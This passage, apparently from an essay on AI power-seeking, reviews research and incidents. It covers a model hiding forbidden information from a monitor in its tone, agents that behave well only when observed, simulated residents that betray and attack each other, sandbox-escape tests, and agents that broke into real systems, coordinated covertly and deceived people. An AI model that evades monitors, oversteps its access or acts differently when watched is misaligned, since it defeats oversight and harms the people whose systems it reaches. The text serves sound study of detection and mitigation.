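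This can happen even if the agent doesn't want power beforehand. In his dissertation, Turner imagines agents that learn to value survival, resources and coalitions because these helped them with their training tasks, and that later take resources from people. He calls the story "implausibly specific", and it is an illustration rather than evidence. But the mechanism is ordinary, and an agent could learn to value something as small as a password in the same way.

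Designers can counter it by scoring any attempt that exceeds the agent's permissions as a failure, but only when they notice the violation. Suppose they subtract 10 from the score whenever a monitor catches the agent using the password. An attempt with the password then scores 28 if caught and 38 if not, while honest work scores 30. If the monitor catches half of these attempts at random, using the password scores 33 on average, so training still favours it. If the agent can tell when the monitor is running, the highest-scoring policy is to work honestly then and use the password the rest of the time, even though no one intended to teach the agent this distinction.

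Farquhar and colleagues observed something like this in an experiment on loans. A language model first rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewrite. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model rarely triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance dropped sharply.

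The model had hidden the information in its tone. It wrote an encouraging summary for a Welsh teacher whose income slightly exceeded expenses, and a doubtful one for an English teacher with the same finances. The monitor could read everything the model wrote, but it was checking for mentions of nationality, and there were none.

A mistake in one training run suggests that the penalty didn't teach the model to hide what it was doing. Farquhar and colleagues had reversed the penalty's sign, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still didn't mention nationality, and still hid it in the tone. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training, so it never discovered that doing so would earn a reward.

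This offers some hope for written principles, because a model already disinclined to use other people's passwords may rarely try one, and training can't reinforce what the model never does. But in the loan experiment, the model's earlier disposition only kept it from mentioning nationality, not from using it once training had produced a way to do so that the disposition didn't cover. A model that would never use an administrator's password might similarly learn to get the same access by asking a trusting colleague to log in for it.

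Designers can also keep a monitor out of training and use it only to measure what the agent does. Training then doesn't reward the agent for evading that monitor, but it doesn't discourage the monitored behaviour either. If the monitor detects a problem, the designers have to look for the cause, which may be a task that nobody can complete with the access provided. This takes more work than adding a penalty, but the designers can still trust the monitor's measurements.

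### Conduct, motive and evidence

Krakovna and Kramar assumed that lessons from training don't carry over to new situations at all. Thorstad argues that this conflicts with what researchers know about current models, which learn general features of situations, such as theft and danger. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. The experiments on delaying shutdown support his argument, since the models applied what they had learned to a new kind of choice.

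But an agent can refuse to steal for different reasons. One that declined administrator rights throughout its training may have learned that such decisions belong to the staff, or it may equally have learned that monitors object when it takes those rights. Either lesson could generalize well to new kinds of access, but an agent that had learned the second would treat the absence of a monitor as permission to take whatever was available.

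Obedience can also hide what an agent would prefer if no one intervened. Thorstad's dog likes to eat disgusting things on walks but drops them when told to. He suggests that an agent might similarly prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks, particularly if it takes the request as a sign that something is wrong. This is a good answer to some worries about shutdown, but it helps less with accumulating power, because people can't ask an agent to give up access they don't know it has.

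Nobody can directly observe whether training has changed an agent's motive or only its conduct, but agents with different motives should behave differently under some conditions. Designers could test for this as the loan experiment did, by changing one feature and keeping the rest the same. They could offer the booking agent the same unneeded access in two sets of trials and tell it in one set that nobody keeps a log. If it took the access in 1% of trials with a log and 20% without, its restraint would depend largely on the log. They could also make the access more valuable from trial to trial. An agent that weighs the benefit against a penalty should eventually take the access, while one that regards the decision as the staff's should keep asking them.

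Even if the agent declined in all 300 trials, the true rate at which it takes such access could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an agent facing 10,000 such choices a day across many clinics would take the access about 100 times a day. The trials are also informative only if the agent believes they are real, because an agent that suspects a test may behave well for that reason, whatever it was told about the log.

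The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence. A model trained on a constitution can give excellent reasons for restraint because its training text contains them. Its working notes may reveal more, but in the loan experiment the notes looked innocent and still carried the forbidden information. If researchers could find and suppress the part of a network that registers being watched, they could test whether the restraint remained, which would be stronger evidence than anything the agent wrote.

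Slingerland's paradox of trying not to try applies to the trainers as well as the agent. Rewarding restraint gives the agent something to gain by it, and may produce a village worthy, someone who appears virtuous without being so. But an agent doesn't have to want the rewards that shaped it. A child whose parents praise her for sharing may come to want the praise, or to want her friends to have the toys. Her parents can find out which by watching what she does when no one will praise her. This test is harder to run on an agent that has learned to check whether it is being observed.

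## What trained agents do with access and resources

Testing whether trained agents take more than they need requires a definition of need. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in a simulated town, bases its definition on survival. An action counts as power-seeking if its main purpose is to gain control, influence or a surplus that the agent doesn't need in order to stay alive for the next few days. It counts as self-preservation if its main purpose is to avert an immediate danger. Robbing a neighbour is therefore self-preservation if the resident is about to starve, but power-seeking if it has a week's supplies. This definition of power-seeking is close to accumulation, though what a helper needs depends on its task.

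Earlier tests often did not distinguish power-seeking from resistance to human control. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that experimenters usually measured power-seeking as a tendency to escape human control or to win by illegitimate means, and that some used resistance to shutdown as a proxy. But an agent that resists shutdown halfway through a set of maths problems may only be trying to finish them. MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of text adventures, labelled power-seeking separately, but only in the choices of fictional characters.

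### A town with barely enough to eat

Zhang and colleagues' town has 25 residents, each run by the language model GPT-4o. A resident starts with seven to nine units of resources, uses about one a day, and disappears if it runs out. It can earn more at one of three factories, where the workers share the output equally. The factories together can produce at most 25 units a day, so even at their best they could barely feed everyone. Residents can also look for information, pay to bring in a new resident, give resources away, propose a merger of two factories, or attack each other. The chance that an attack succeeds is

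1/(1 + e^−(a − t))

where a is what the attacker owns and t is what the target owns. With equal holdings the chance is 50%, and with two more units than the target it is about 88%. A successful attacker takes everything the target has, and the target is gone. A failed attack has no direct cost.

The researchers gave residents a short description of the residents' values. One version described them as valuing "power and control over resources, people, and outcomes", and another as rejecting power and believing in equality. Other versions raised or lowered benevolence, respect for tradition and seven other values. Another model, GPT-5, then read the logs and counted several kinds of behaviour.

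Valuing power increased power-seeking and betrayal most strongly. The more residents valued power, the more often they betrayed and deceived each other (correlation of 0.87 for both). Where residents rejected power, the correlations were −0.87 for betrayal and −0.97 for deception. In one log, a resident invites a second to join a "guaranteed attack" on a third, then attacks the second. Valuing power also went with more cooperation, but the researchers counted planning an attack together as cooperation.

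The number of power-seekers mattered too. The town's population fell sharply once somewhere between half and three-quarters of the residents valued power.

However, rejecting power did not make the town safe. Zhang and colleagues estimated how many residents a stable town could lose before it would tend to collapse: about 19 when nobody had a description of their values, 11 when half the residents rejected power, and 5 when half rejected benevolence. In the logs, residents who rejected power gave each other resources but cared so much about equality that they had little reason to expand the town. They had a reason not to contend with others but no reason to benefit them, which the water in chapter 8 of the *Daodejing* also does.

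The study is better evidence of how GPT-4o behaves when a prompt describes its values than of any values it has on its own. The prompt told every resident to stay "fully in character", so a resident described as valuing power may have been playing a tyrant. The prompt also explained that more cash makes attacks more likely to succeed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt creates only temporary tendencies and that such a harsh setting makes cooperation unusually important. A second model, from Mistral, showed similar patterns.

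The labels are also less certain than the definitions suggest. One resident wanted cash "to survive and increase my strength", which fits both definitions, but the study presents that resident's attack as self-preservation. The researchers checked 30 log segments by hand and found no errors, but they acknowledge that the judging model may share the residents' biases.

### How much instructions matter

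If a few sentences can make the same model generous or treacherous, a test's results depend heavily on its wording. In some of the earlier experiments that Summerfield and colleagues review, researchers prompted the model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and told it that "nothing else matters". The model then found out that its developers wanted something else and that it could disable an oversight mechanism, which some models did. In another experiment, agents playing chess against a very strong program sometimes altered the board in their own favour, especially if researchers had told them in the prompt that they couldn't win by normal play.

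Summerfield and colleagues compare this work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Anecdotes impressed researchers, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded all the interactions between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Prompting an agent to succeed at all costs may similarly produce the behaviour that the experimenter hopes to see. Summerfield and colleagues want fewer anecdotes, proper control conditions and a clear statement of the more mundane explanations that a test has to rule out.

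This is a fair criticism of many studies up to mid-2025, but it doesn't refute them all. In one test, models sometimes overwrote a command to shut down even though they were explicitly instructed not to, which no cue in the prompt explains. Prompted behaviour can also still be harmful, since a principal who wants power could write such a prompt for an agent with real access. The town had a baseline and hundreds of runs, so much of the criticism doesn't apply to it, but its residents were still given their values.

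### An open door in the sandbox

Developers usually run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach, but sandboxes sometimes have unanticipated weaknesses. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of what Claude models do when they find such a weakness. Anthropic now runs the test on new models before release. The agent gets a routine job in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox, such as a file, a password or a simulated internet service, would help it finish. The prompt may create urgency or encourage the agent to search, but it contains no request to leave the sandbox and no permission to use what is outside.

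*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes a test with 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The test records whether an agent reaches or tries to reach outside the sandbox, whether it uses what it finds there, and whether it does so without reasonable grounds to think it has permission. Anthropic's newest models, the Claude 5.5 series and Claude Mythos 5.2, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used something they found there without reasonable grounds in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

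The best-known results come from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's safety testing. The news site Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. These figures are consistent with the middle count, which includes cases where the agent had some reason to think the use was allowed. If they are from that count, Mythos 5 had such a reason in about a third of the cases where it used something from outside the sandbox.

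Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, finds the results more reassuring than a headline about escapes would suggest. I agree about misuse, which has fallen a great deal within one family of models. Anthropic isn't sure why, but thinks that training on examples and tasks with clear boundaries may have helped. However, the newest models still test whether they can get past limits on their access in at least a fifth of scenarios, where a non-contending helper would more often ask who controls that access.

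Models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when Anthropic gave them a prompt that described the sandbox and its limits and asked them to stop and report if they lacked permission. With this prompt, the newest models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses and had a separate system check commands before they ran. With all of these measures, use of outside access without good grounds fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the five other models tested.

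Much of the agents' reaching for outside access was therefore probably carelessness about permission. An agent determined to gain access would have less reason to stop after reading a rule, though a calculating one might hold back if it expected somebody to check. The clinic could easily tell the booking agent which accounts belong to the staff and have it report any password it finds.

The test can't show whether an agent accumulates power, because the bait always helps with the job and the scenario ends when the job does. To make it more informative, designers could sometimes leave a password exposed that was useful in general but not for the current job. A booking agent that copied a password in 30% of trials when it helped with the job, but in only 1% when it didn't, would be cutting corners, whereas a rate of 25% when it didn't help would mean the agent was collecting access. Designers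 could also give the agent a second job a week later and check whether it still had the password from the first.

### Incidents on real systems

Some agents have also gained access to real systems, mainly during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Those 700 seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them more than to steal the answers.

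The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found three incidents and later a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left it connected to the open internet, and it gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems.

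The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate in this test could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

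These tests asked agents to break into things and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic's released models have, so their rates don't apply to an agent that books appointments. An October 2026 report from Anthropic, which is closer to everyday work, describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model encountered a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

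### Seeking power or finishing the job

Most of these agents seem to have been trying to finish a task. METR's finding about scores suggests this, and so does Anthropic's monitoring of Claude. In a safety document covering Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and judges that these actions served the user's task rather than any independent goal of the model.

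This is reassuring for anyone who feared that the models had secret ambitions. But it isn't evidence against instrumental convergence, which is meant to apply even to a can-collecting robot with no ambitions. It is more useful to ask whether the agents accumulated anything or only overstepped to finish the job.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closest to accumulating power. Knowing how a test awards marks helps with almost anything the test might reward, and the message board let hundreds of agents use what a few had learned. As a group, they gained an ability to coordinate that nobody had granted them. They may have wanted this ability only to raise their scores, and it is unclear whether they would have given up any of it afterwards.

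The four incidents in which Claude believed it was in a simulation are the weakest evidence of power-seeking, because a model that thinks it is attacking a practice target doesn't think it is taking anything from anyone. But an agent that is less careful whenever it thinks nothing is real will do harm whenever it is wrong about that. The British test is harder to excuse because the model deceived real people, although it did so to complete the exercise it had been given.

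A helper is no longer non-contending once it takes access that somebody else had the right to refuse, whatever its purpose. Its purpose is more useful for predicting what it will do next. An agent that cuts corners will overstep when it gets stuck, so its owners can help by giving it tasks it can finish with the access it has, or by answering its requests quickly. An agent that collects access for later use will also take it when it isn't stuck. Most of the incidents look like corner-cutting, but few of the tests could have detected an agent collecting access for later use.

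### Agents that suspect a test

Another weakness of all the results from deliberate tests is that models often suspect they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model may consider this possibility without changing what it does, so it is more important to know how often suspicion affects its choices.

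Anthropic has tried to measure evaluation awareness using the model's internal states. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with tools for reading these states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a definite choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The system card gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much, and cheema argues that Anthropic should measure this.

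The omission matters because an agent can have a low overall rate of misuse but a high rate when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent suspects a test in 96% of scenarios and misuses access in 1% of those, but in 16% of the rest. Its overall rate would be 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 16%, or 1.6%, which is no higher than the rate for the worst of the newest models in the weakened sandboxes. The sandbox results don't show that Claude behaves like this, but the overall rate alone can't rule it out.

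Suspicion of being tested could also make a model look worse than it is. An agent that thinks a sandbox is a game may see no harm in looking for a way out, but might leave a real hospital's records alone. Comparing scenarios that aroused suspicion with those that didn't wouldn't isolate the effect of suspicion, because more tempting scenarios may also be more obvious tests. Researchers would have to vary the suspicion while keeping the temptation constant. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

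Apart from suspicion, the scenarios are artificial in several ways. The sandbox test always put a useful object within easy reach, which rarely happens in a normal working day, and ran without the safeguards that protect real products. But an agent that keeps a clinic's diary for a year has far longer to come across a weakness than one that does a single job. Anthropic warns against treating its rates as the probability of misuse in ordinary use, and these differences make it hard to say even whether the rates are too high or too low.

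### Low rates and many agents

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so the rate per opportunity must have been higher than four in 481 million. The fourth incident dated from January, but the company's first search missed it, and Anthropic found it in its own records only in August, when it was already looking for such cases.

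When many copies of an agent are at work, misuse can also be frequent without any one owner noticing. Suppose the booking agents of 10,000 clinics together come across 1,000 passwords a day that they shouldn't use. At the newest models' rates in the sandbox test, they would misuse 6 to 16 of them a day. At ten a day, a single clinic would have one case every 1,000 days on average, and its staff could easily dismiss it as a mistake. Only someone who could look across all the clinics would see the pattern.
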